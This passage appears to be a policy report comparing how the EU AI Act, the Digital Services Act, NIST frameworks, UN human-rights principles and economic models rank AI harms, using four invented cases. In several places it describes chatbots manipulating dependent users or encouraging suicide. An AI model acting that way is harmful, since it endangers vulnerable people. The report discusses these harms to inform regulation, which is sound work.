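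The Commission could not add companion chatbots to the high-risk list in Annex III, because emotional support is not one of the list's eight areas. Adding a ninth area would take new legislation. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression might be high-risk as a medical device, but an ordinary companion would not be. The Commission published its first review of the bans and the high-risk list on 22 May 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy research group. The amendments adopted that July left Annex III unchanged. A wider evaluation, which must consider whether the list needs new areas, is due by August 2028.

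### Is a list the right way to rank?

*Taking AI Risks Seriously* (Novelli et al., 2024) argues that the Act can misjudge the size of a risk because its categories depend on broad fields of application, and proposes judging specific scenarios instead. Its model borrows from climate science, where researchers estimate risk from the hazard, the people exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and how well they can respond. Under such a model, the same chatbot could be low risk when it helps an adult plan a holiday and high risk when it counsels a child at night.

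Martin Ebers, a law professor, made a related criticism in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that the Act doesn't weigh risks against benefits properly, relies too little on evidence and lacks case-by-case classification. His point about benefits is strongest for the original list. Article 7 makes benefits a criterion for later additions, but a company whose system is already listed cannot avoid the Act's requirements by showing that the system does more good than harm.

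The main defense of a list is that it gives companies legal certainty. The European Commission stresses in its draft that a provider must classify its system before putting it on the market, when the system may have no users. At that point a company can know that its software will grade exams, but not how many people will use it or how many it will hurt. The classification also has the same effect in every member country, whereas 27 national authorities judging individual scenarios could reach different answers.

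This is a good reason to have a list, but it doesn't explain why duties must apply only to listed uses. A law can impose duties on a product after release, once its user numbers or record of harm reach a certain level. The EU already does this with its largest online platforms. The list also doesn't provide complete certainty. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III alone is almost 150 pages long, and the Commission missed the legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for final guidelines.

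### Systemic risk: reach as part of the definition

Reach has a larger role in the rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that power products like ChatGPT. Some of these models carry systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition also requires that the risk can be "propagated at scale across the value chain".

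This phrase refers to one flaw turning up in many products, not to harm spreading from victim to victim. The value chain runs from the company that trains a model to the companies that build products on it and the people who use them. If a model gives dangerous advice about medicines, the flaw can turn up in a pharmacy's assistant, a fitness app and a school's homework helper. The definition could therefore include harm that happens to one person at a time, in thousands of separate conversations. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

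In practice, the computing power used in training usually decides which models the Act classifies as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary abilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these concern the model itself, such as its size, training data, accepted kinds of input and test results, but two concern reach. One is the model's impact on the market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no fixed figure.

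Both figures measure exposure rather than injury. A model that 10,000 accountants use to format spreadsheets would meet the business test, but a model behind a companion app with five million lonely users would not if the app's maker were its only business customer. The Commission could still designate the second model, but only under the other criteria.

Companies that provide models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission presents the code as a practical compliance tool. Companies that followed formal technical standards would be legally presumed to comply, but the Commission has not yet requested any standards for these models.

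The code's safety chapter lists six features that help to show a risk is systemic: it grows with the model's abilities, it grows with the model's reach, it can happen quickly, it can set off further harms, it is hard or impossible to reverse, or a few people or events can cause a very large effect. Signatories consider these features together, so a risk can be systemic without being irreversible. By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework excludes a risk that misses any one criterion.

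Signatories must always assess the same four risks as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, including harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot detect, which seems to describe a chatbot with a dependent user. But a single user is not a large population and is usually not a high-stakes decision-maker. The same conduct could therefore fall outside the code's definition and still break the Act's ban on manipulation, where one victim is enough.

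Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health. This is probably the code's best way of covering private failures. A company that found signs of crisis in a small share of a huge number of conversations could treat them together as a public health risk. The company makes this judgement first, although the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can question it.

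### One death as a serious incident

The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, and here it counts harm in the opposite way from California's law. In AGORA's copy, a serious incident is a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

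Under the EU AI Act, a single death or serious injury qualifies as a serious incident. Only disruption to infrastructure has to be irreversible to qualify. If an AI system shuts down a region's electricity for a day and engineers restore it, the disruption may not be irreversible. But if a patient on a home ventilator dies during the power cut, the death qualifies by itself.

For high-risk systems, Article 73 gives providers 15 days to report most serious incidents once they have established that the system probably caused them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which is roughly an unlawful act that harms people's shared interests in several member countries. Providers therefore have to report a breach that affects several countries sooner than one person's death. This makes sense if the shorter deadline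 is meant to help regulators stop a harm that is still reaching new people, but it would be a poor guide to which harm is worse.

An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk, so Article 73 would not apply to it. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents. This is the clearest rule in the Act for a private failure. The Commission published a reporting template for these providers in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the code of practice, they should make a first report of a death within ten days if they know or reasonably suspect that their model was involved. OpenAI, for example, would have to report a user's death in those circumstances, although one death is far below its own threshold for severe harm.

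The reporting rules have a gap below the largest models. A small company might build a companion app on a model that the Act does not class as systemic. The app would not be high-risk either, so the rules would not require anyone to report a user's death. Even when a report is required, somebody must first connect the death to the conversation, which often involved only the user and the chatbot.

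### The Digital Services Act comparison

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, is more explicit about how to judge severity. The first factor is exposure, since the law's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Those companies must assess the risks their services create for elections, children, public health and people's physical and mental well-being, among other things.

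The Digital Services Act tells companies to consider severity and probability. Recital 79, part of its explanatory introduction, suggests that a company could consider whether the harm could affect a large number of people, whether it could be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the previous situation. The last question is almost the same as the test of reversibility used here, and the Act lists it separately from the number of people affected. Article 7 of the AI Act contains the same two ideas, but applies them when the Commission revises a list, whereas the Digital Services Act makes companies apply them to their own products, normally every year.

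The July 2026 amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor under the AI Act for AI systems that are, or are built into, very large platforms or search engines. The amendments give these services' reach and potential for large social harms as reasons. Assessment of such a system starts with the risk assessment required by the Digital Services Act. Having many users can therefore change who supervises an AI system and what its provider must assess, without changing its tier under the AI Act.

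That could matter for chatbots. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well above the 45 million threshold. For a service that the Commission designates, a few deaths among many users would raise both of the recital's main factors. A company can still give the risk a low score, but outside auditors have to examine its assessment.

### Which rules apply now

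The amendments delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The first European standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The rules on general-purpose models were not delayed and became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover a general chatbot that badly harms one user? |
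|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 | Yes, if the chatbot manipulated the user or exploited a vulnerability |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Only if the company treats such cases together as a systemic risk |
| Serious-incident reports for those models | The same dates | Yes, for a death or serious harm to health |
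| Duty to tell users they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes, but it prevents few of these harms |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes, but only for that kind of harm |
| Duties and incident reports for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk |
| The same for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Only if it is, for example, a medical device |

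The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 July, according to *AI Act*, a timetable from the law firm Arendt. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, so the treatment of general-purpose chatbots could change again.

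### Cases A to D under the Act

Case D, the faulty benefits system, faces the most demanding rules before anyone uses it. Annex III lists systems that decide whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so this one would be high-risk however many claimants it had. An official signs each refusal, but that would not exempt the system, since human involvement does not change its purpose. A wrongful refusal might also count as a serious incident if it breached a duty that protects fundamental rights. But a system that a public authority already uses and does not significantly change has until August 2030 to comply.

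For case A, the attack that might kill 1,000 people, the main protection is the duties on general-purpose models. If the attackers would need a highly capable model to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, the risk is on the code's mandatory list. It stays on the list despite its 1% probability, though the company would consider that figure in its assessment. If a less capable model would be enough, those duties might not apply to anyone.

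The chatbot in case B contributes to 80 deaths a year, and its place in the Act depends on which rule a regulator uses. As a general chatbot, it may be in the transparency tier, below the benefits system. It is unclear whether it counts as a systemic risk, because separate deaths like these don't fit the code's definition of manipulation but might fit a risk to public mental health. The incident rule covers it most clearly. If the provider knew about every death and linked each one to the chatbot, the provider would send the AI Office a report every four or five days, which would at least show a pattern. The Act does not set a number of deaths at which the chatbot would move up a tier.

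Case C reaches 50 million people, more than any other case except B, and mostly triggers duties to inform. The maker of the AI tool must mark its output as artificial, and a professional who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. A private person who posts one for fun has no such duty under the Act. If the post appeared on a very large platform, the platform would have to consider such posts in its assessment under the Digital Services Act, where the quick correction would count towards a lower severity.

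So the Act places case D in a higher tier than case B, although only B involves any known deaths. One argument for this is that the claimants cannot refuse to deal with the agency, and the state has power over them that a chatbot company lacks. Article 7 counts both as reasons for concern. They are reasons to regulate benefits systems strictly, but they don't explain why a use that contributes to more deaths should have to fit one of eight areas before anyone can compare the two uses.

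## NIST and human-rights methods: rating each case

Neither NIST nor the United Nations sets a minimum size of harm. An organisation that follows their guidance lists the harms it can foresee, rates each one and works down the list. The result depends on the rating method, most of which NIST leaves open. A method written for the Council of Europe rates each harm with a sum simple enough to do by hand.

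### What NIST asks for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern (setting up policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying what could go wrong and for whom), Measure (testing for it), and Manage (deciding what to do about it).

Rating starts in Map, where staff record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they have identified, drawing on the expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. In Manage, they decide which risks to treat first according to impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. They can reduce a high-priority risk, transfer it (to an insurer, for example), avoid it or accept it.

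NIST counts harm to one person as well as harm to a community or the planet, so a single user's death belongs on the list. But it does not explain how to combine severity and reach into one magnitude. One company could multiply the two while another considers only the worst injury. Both would be following the guidance, and they could rank the same harms in opposite orders.

NIST also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims. Existing laws and industry rules come first, and where there are none, the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance. This suits a framework meant for hospitals, banks and game studios, but the company that sets the tolerance is often not the one that suffers the harm. NIST wants companies to consult users and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance",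 so a company with a high tolerance can also decide that it needs to consult fewer people.

Safety risks that could cause serious injury or death call for the most urgent priority and the most thorough process. Systems that deal directly with people may deserve a higher initial priority than systems that only exchange data with other machines. An organisation should safely stop developing and deploying a system whose risk is unacceptable. NIST's examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and catastrophic risk.

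Any one of those three conditions is enough to stop a system. The chatbot in case B contributes to 80 deaths a year, so severe harm is occurring. The attack in case A is a catastrophic risk if a 1% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths counts as one. On a plain reading, NIST would want the makers of both systems to stop until they could manage the risk, even though the deaths in case B happen one at a time. The framework is voluntary, however, so it can't force them to stop.

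NIST is also more careful than OpenAI about harms that are difficult to measure. OpenAI tracks only measurable risks, while NIST asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure. NIST warns that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. Documenting these risks keeps private failures on the list, but they can still go untreated for years.

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) try to fill in what NIST leaves open. They tell developers of large models to treat some steps as a minimum, including setting thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also list factors that can make a harm severe or catastrophic. These include a capacity to manipulate people and "correlated robustness failures", in which the same weakness shows up in many places at once. The second factor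 comes close to describing case B, where one flaw in one model causes 80 deaths in 80 separate conversations, a pattern that California's single-incident rule does not account for.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) applies the general framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. According to NIST, the risks of these systems vary by the stage of the system's life at which they arise, their source, their scope and their time scale.

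Scope here means the level at which a risk exists, not the number of victims. A risk may exist in one model, in one application, or across a whole "ecosystem" of products and organisations. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, for example, the same person may be rejected by all of them.

Time scale is how quickly a risk materialises. NIST's examples are a deepfake image, which can cause immediate or prolonged emotional harm, and disinformation, which can erode trust in public institutions over a long time. NIST covers slow harms in general, whereas OpenAI tracks them only if they are irremediable.

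The profile then names twelve risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation (false statements made with confidence)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
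- value chain and component integration.

NIST lists the risks alphabetically and does not rank them, so weapons of mass destruction come first, under "CBRN", and child sexual abuse material comes eleventh.

NIST puts emotional reliance on AI under human-AI configuration, a category that also covers people who trust AI too much or too little. It gives emotional reliance one sentence in its description of that category, saying that "emotional entanglement" between people and AI systems could harm people psychologically. NIST puts advice to self-harm under dangerous content, where it also notes that users tell chatbots about mental health problems and react badly to unhelpful answers when in distress. A conversation like those in case B could involve both risks, so a company that gave each category to a separate team might see only half of the problem.

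Emotional entanglement appears again in NIST's suggested actions, as one of the factors for companies to consider when they sort generative AI systems into risk tiers. Others include harm to fundamental rights or public safety, possible malicious use and unequal effects on different groups. The factors don't explicitly include the number of people affected or reversibility. NIST also suggests that companies consider users' entanglement before they retire a system. Withdrawing a system usually reduces harm, but a user who depends on a companion chatbot may be hurt when the company switches it off.

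NIST suggests that companies keep an up-to-date ranking of their own risks and consider allocating resources by severity and likelihood. Its profile covers only risks that had some evidence in July 2024 and leaves out speculative ones from more advanced systems. That favours harms that are already happening, such as case B, over an attack nobody has yet carried out. The profile also dates quickly. At the time, NIST reported research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine in planning biological attacks, but the models of 2026 are far more capable.

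### NIST's revisions in 2026

NIST is revising its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the agency's web page for the framework. NIST's online copy of the framework's *Executive Summary* says the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST doesn't seem to have published a revised version by early December 2026.

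If NIST extended that instruction to the Generative AI Profile, it would affect information integrity most. Case C, the false post seen by 50 million people, might be removed from the list, while cases A and B would stay on it. Removing a topic is a cruder way to lower its priority than giving it a low rating, because the guidance would no longer prompt companies to rate it.

The only new AI profile NIST has under way in 2026 that bears on ranking is for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and its concept note came out in April. In October, NIST published a draft on how technology risks fit among a company's other risks, with comments due by 7 December. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to describe risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. The draft covers "super intelligence", the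 term NIST now uses as the title of its general page on AI.

Those terms measure harm to the organisation. A death that nobody links to a chatbot doesn't hurt its maker's finances or reputation, so it would hardly count on this scale. The draft doesn't replace the AI framework, which still counts harm to individuals directly, but a board that reads just the summary for executives would see only the company's losses.

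### The UN Guiding Principles: one high rating is enough

An older version of NIST's web page, NIST (2025), directed readers to a State Department guide on managing AI's risks to human rights, but the 2026 version does not. Human-rights assessment has a longer history outside NIST. Its main text is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles apply to all companies and are not legally binding.

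Under the Guiding Principles, a company judges the severity of an impact by its scale (gravity), its scope (the number of people affected, which is not what NIST means by scope) and its irremediable character. Under Principle 24, a company that can't address every impact at once should begin with the most severe and those that delay would make irremediable.

The UN human rights office's guide to the principles adds that an impact does not need more than one of these characteristics to be severe. As logic, this is:

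$$\text{severe} = \text{grave} \lor \text{widespread} \lor \text{irremediable}$$

A harm has to meet only one of this rule's criteria, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires more than one. A single suicide that a chatbot encouraged meets two of this rule's criteria, because it is both grave and irremediable, but OpenAI's framework leaves it out.

An "or" rule counts too many cases as severe. Cases A and B are both grave and irremediable, case C is widespread, and case D involves 20,000 people, some of whom lost their homes. A company could call all four severe and still not know how to rank them. The commentary on the principles partly answers this by making severity relative, so a company compares its own impacts with one another. But it doesn't explain how to weigh different kinds of harm, such as a number of misled voters against one death.

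The UN guide gives probability less weight than NIST's framework does. It makes severity the predominant factor for human rights, though probability can help decide the order in some circumstances. Of the two deadly cases, case A ranks first by severity alone and case B ranks first by expected deaths. The guide would allow either order.

Principle 24's rule about delay is easier to apply. In case D, a claimant a week from eviction should go ahead of one with savings, even if the agency owes both the same amount, because back payment after the eviction won't restore the first claimant's home.

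### A points system for human rights

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2022), of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, turned this kind of judgement into arithmetic. They wrote *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems* as a proposal for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. An assessor gives each possible harm points for gravity, for the number of people affected and for likelihood:

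| Points | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 1 to 10,000 | – |
| 1 | Moderate or minor | 10,001 to 100,000 | Unlikely |
| 1.5 | – | 100,001 to 1,000,000 | – |
| 2 | Serious | More than 1,000,000 | Possible |
| 3 | Critical | – | Likely |
| 4 | Catastrophic | – | Very likely |

The first two numbers add up to what the researchers call severity, and adding the third gives a risk index:

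$$\text{risk index} = \text{gravity} + \text{people affected} + \text{likelihood}$$

Totals can range from 2.5 to 10. Reversibility is not scored separately, but it is part of the definitions of gravity. Loss of life and irreversible injury count as catastrophic, lasting damage to a person's dignity or integrity as critical, and temporary damage as serious.

This table can rank severe harm to one person above lesser harm to many. Before likelihood is considered, a single death scores 4.5, while serious but temporary harm scores only 4, even if it affects a billion people. A threshold based on the number of victims could not produce that ranking.

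The four invented cases are rated as follows, counting the total number of people hurt over a year and treating everyone who saw the false post in case C as affected.

| Case | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B: 80 separate deaths a year | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| C: 50 million people see a false post for a day | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
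| D: 20,000 people lose benefits for six months | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Case B ranks first, as it does by expected deaths. But the scores depend on choices that another assessor could make differently. Rating the false post as a minor harm would lower case C to 7, the same score as case D. Counting the lost homes as lasting damage would raise case D to 8.

The biggest choice is whether to rate likelihood for one user or for all users together. Some user will almost certainly die in case B this year, so it gets 4 points. The chance for any particular user is one in 10 million, which is surely "unlikely" and worth 1 point. An assessor who rated the risk to one user at a time would give case B a total of 5.5, the same as case A, and would miss that the chatbot contributes to 80 deaths. A safety team that reviews one conversation at a time could easily make this mistake. By contrast, an assessor who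 counted the 800 million people exposed to the chatbot, instead of the 80 who die, would give case B the maximum of 10.

In November 2024 the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts: an analysis of the context, consultation with the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Assessors consider scale, scope, probability and reversibility, which is now a factor in its own right. The adopted method drops the earlier points and gives no formula for combining the factors. This avoids the false precision of a score like 8.5, but two careful assessors can rank the same harms differently, with no arithmetic to show where they disagreed.

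### Why adding up ranks can go wrong

The points in a table like the Turing Institute's are ranks. "Catastrophic" is worse than "critical", but nothing establishes that the gap between them is as large as the gap between "serious" and "critical". This matters when an assessor adds the ranks, because the total depends on the size of the gaps.

Suppose a shop's chatbot is very likely to give a few customers slightly wrong opening hours. Its risk index is 1 for gravity, 0.5 for the number of people and 4 for likelihood. The total is 5.5, the same as for case A, an attack with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. Many companies multiply severity by likelihood instead, which makes the ranking worse. Case A then scores 4.5 × 1 = 4.5 and the wrong opening hours score 1.5 × 4 = 6, so the company would fix the opening hours first.

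Wide bands cause a different error. If the attack in case A killed 10,000 people instead of 1,000, its expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, more than the 80 in case B. But its risk index would still be 5.5, below case B's 8.5, because 1,000 and 10,000 fall in the same band.

Adding points isn't always a mistake. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

$$\log(p \times h) = \log p + \log h$$

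and adding points gives the same order as expected harm if every point stands for the same multiple. On the Richter scale for earthquakes, for instance, each step is a tenfold increase in measured movement. The Turing points don't work this way. In the bands for people affected, ten times as many victims add half a point. If "unlikely" means about 1% and "very likely" means nearly 100%, a hundredfold increase in probability adds 3 points, so a tenfold increase is worth about 1.5. Likelihood then counts for three times as much as the number of victims. That is why case A does so badly.

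The US risk analyst Cox examined these problems in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and consequence along the other. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can also give the smaller risk a higher rating, and when more frequent hazards tend to be milder, it can be worse than useless.

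Even a grid of four squares can rate a smaller expected harm above a larger one. Suppose probability and harm each run from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 count as high. A hazard with one high rating is a medium risk, and a hazard with none is a low risk. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a harm of 0.1 is then a medium risk, with an expected harm (probability times harm) of 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both measures is a low risk, but its expected harm is about 0.14, more than twice as large. Among all hazards whose probability and harm add up to 0.75, every low risk has a higher expected harm than every medium risk.

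AI harms probably follow roughly that pattern, since trivial chatbot mistakes happen constantly and deaths are rare. The objection therefore applies more to AI than to a field where the gravest hazards are also the most common. It applies less to a score used only to decide how closely to examine a project, as Leslie and colleagues intended. A half-point error would then lead to some unnecessary consultation, whereas the same error in setting a budget could lead to deaths.

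Using real numbers where they exist avoids this problem. Case B's 80 deaths can go straight into a calculation of expected harm, and converting them into a 4, a 0.5 and another 4 loses information. The problem remains for harms that have no good numbers.

### AI Harmonics: ranking without numbers

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that uses only the order of severity of AI harms. It argues that precise severity scores for AI incidents are often arbitrary. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, have given the same incident different severity ratings because they lacked full information. The paper also argues that people can more easily agree that one harm is worse than another than on how much worse it is.

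Vei and colleagues take their data from the AIAAIC Repository, an open collection of incidents and controversies involving AI. Human annotators label the harms in each incident, and the incidents are grouped by kind of harm, such as political, physical or financial. For each kind, Vei and colleagues summarize how the incidents are distributed over the severity levels in one number, a variant of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms had the highest concentration, and they conclude that these need the most urgent attention. The ranking stayed stable when they changed the order of the severity levels or added errors to the labels.

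The method avoids the opening-hours problem because likelihood points never enter the sum, but it is doubtful that it uses only the order of the levels. The researchers compare their figure with the Criticality Index, a cybersecurity measure based on the average rank of the incidents, and state that on purely ranked data each is a linear transformation of the other. An average of ranks depends on the gaps between levels. If ten incidents are all at level 3 of 4, and ten others are split evenly between levels 1 and 4, the first group averages 3 and the second 2.5, so the first ranks higher. That order is hard to defend if level 3 is a lost week's pay and level 4 is a death. Shuffling the levels or adding errors to the labels doesn't test for this problem.

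Concentration also does not measure how many incidents of a kind of harm there are. Ten political incidents and ten thousand could have the same concentration if they were spread over the levels in the same proportions. Case A would get no rank, because an attack that has never happened has no incidents to label, and case B would be ranked only on the deaths that somebody had linked to the chatbot and reported.

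## When irreversible harm deserves extra weight

Most of the rules described so far give some weight to whether a harm is permanent, but none offers a way to work out how much. Since 1974, economists have had a fairly exact answer for decisions that nobody can reverse, though these are not always the decisions that do permanent harm to people.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. Officials who preserve the forest can still allow logging later, but clearing it is irreversible. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, allowing logging now also takes away their chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher argued that officials should adjust the expected benefits of logging to reflect this loss. Economists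 call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value."

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by studying plans for a ring road that threatened public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average outcome make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Suppose a company can release an AI product now or wait a year. If it releases now, the product earns 10 this year. Next year the product earns another 10 if it turns out to be safe, which has a probability of 0.8, or loses 60 if it turns out to be harmful, which has a probability of 0.2. These figures include everyone's gains and losses as well as the company's own. Suppose also that researchers will find out during the year whether the product is safe, even if the company doesn't release it. The company's three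 possible positions are worth:

$$\text{release, cannot withdraw} = 10 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 60 = 6$$

$$\text{wait, release only if safe} = 0 + 0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

$$\text{release, can withdraw} = 10 + 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 18$$

If the company can't withdraw the product, it should wait. A manager who compared only releasing now, worth 6, with never releasing, worth 0, would release the product without noticing that this gives up the option to wait, worth 8. If the company can withdraw the product, it should release immediately, because it can collect this year's 10 and still avoid the loss of 60.

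Waiting gives up a certain gain of 10 this year and avoids an expected loss of 12 (0.2 × 60). If the loss is 60, waiting is better only when the probability of harm is above one in six. At a probability of 10%, an irreversible release would be worth 13 and waiting 9.

For waiting to be worthwhile, the company also has to learn something in the meantime. If it knew no more after a year, it would face a gamble worth 8 − 12 = −4 and would decline it. Waiting would then be worth nothing, and releasing now would be better even if the release were irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, quotes Fisher's later summary of the conditions: uncertainty about costs and benefits, a prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one irreversible option.

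Even when all three conditions hold, the result doesn't always hold. Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied simple cases, such as all-or-nothing choices. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

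### Withdrawing the cause and restoring the victim

In the example, "cannot withdraw" describes the product. The loss of 60 could be deaths or equally bad lost wages, and the arithmetic would be the same. Option value depends only on whether the company can stop the losses once it learns about them.

If a user dies after a private conversation with a chatbot, the death is permanent, but the company can change the model the next day. By contrast, if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. The company can't recall those copies, even if the harm that follows is minor and easy to repair.

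| | Victims can get back to where they were | Victims cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The company can withdraw the cause | A bank's own AI filter freezes an account overnight | A chatbot on the company's servers encourages a suicide |
| The company cannot withdraw the cause | Criminals use published weights for small card frauds, which banks refund | Attackers use published weights to help build a weapon |

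"Irremediable" can refer to either the rows or the columns of this table. OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion seems to concern the rows, and the UN's test concerns the columns. The card frauds might therefore be irremediable in OpenAI's sense but not the UN's. The suicide is irremediable in the UN's sense whatever the company does to the chatbot.

OpenAI's criterion can therefore miss a permanent loss. Suppose a homework chatbot does so much of a pupil's thinking that she falls two years behind and never catches up. The harm isn't instantaneous, and the company can end it by changing the chatbot, but that won't give the pupil back the schooling she lost.

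### If every loss is irreversible

Sunstein raises an objection to giving irreversible harm extra weight. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense, and a label that fits everything can't help anyone set priorities. If someone plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, they can't get the afternoon back. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody can supply that oil on the original date.

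Sunstein answers that people who worry about irreversible environmental damage mean one of two more specific things. One is option value, and the other is that some losses differ in kind from a loss of money. Nothing can replace an extinct species, and someone who thought of the species as equivalent to a sum of money would misunderstand what was lost. He doesn't take this to mean that such things are infinitely valuable, since people accept limits on what they will pay to protect a species, or even their own children.

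This second idea fits a death better than option value does, but it doesn't come with a number. It is a reason to distrust scales that treat a given number of casualties as equal to a given number of dollars. It can't help us choose between case A (the rare attack) and case B (the chatbot deaths), because both involve the same kind of loss.

Sunstein also considers a simpler meaning, in which irreversibility is "simply an aspect of seriousness." In his example, air pollution would kill 200 people a year, and the irreversibility of those deaths is part of what makes them worse than 200 illnesses. Permanence alone doesn't make a harm serious, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly matters.

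A company that gives a death the top score for severity has already counted its irreversibility, so adding points for irreversibility would count the same fact twice. The Turing Institute's points system avoids this, but assessors who follow the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method have to be careful not to double-count, because it treats reversibility as a separate factor.

Sunstein also warns that there can be irreversible losses on both sides. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions avoids permanent damage to the climate, but it can also commit a country to equipment it can't resell or to nuclear power stations with permanent risks of their own. In the example, the company can never recover the 10 it gives up by waiting. If the product is a tool that finds tumours, that loss might include people who die during the delay, and their deaths should count the same as any the product would cause.

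### Economic models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply a similar argument to a whole economy. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If this happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it was clear that the models harmed learning.

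Time without a disaster is good news in their model. In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years, the probability that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%:

$$\frac{0.2 \times e^{-1}}{0.2 \times e^{-1} + 0.8} \approx 0.08$$

Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and that damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and by their formula only about 3% of sectors would have switched after 20. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost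 60 years, because in this model the damage grows with the technology's abilities.

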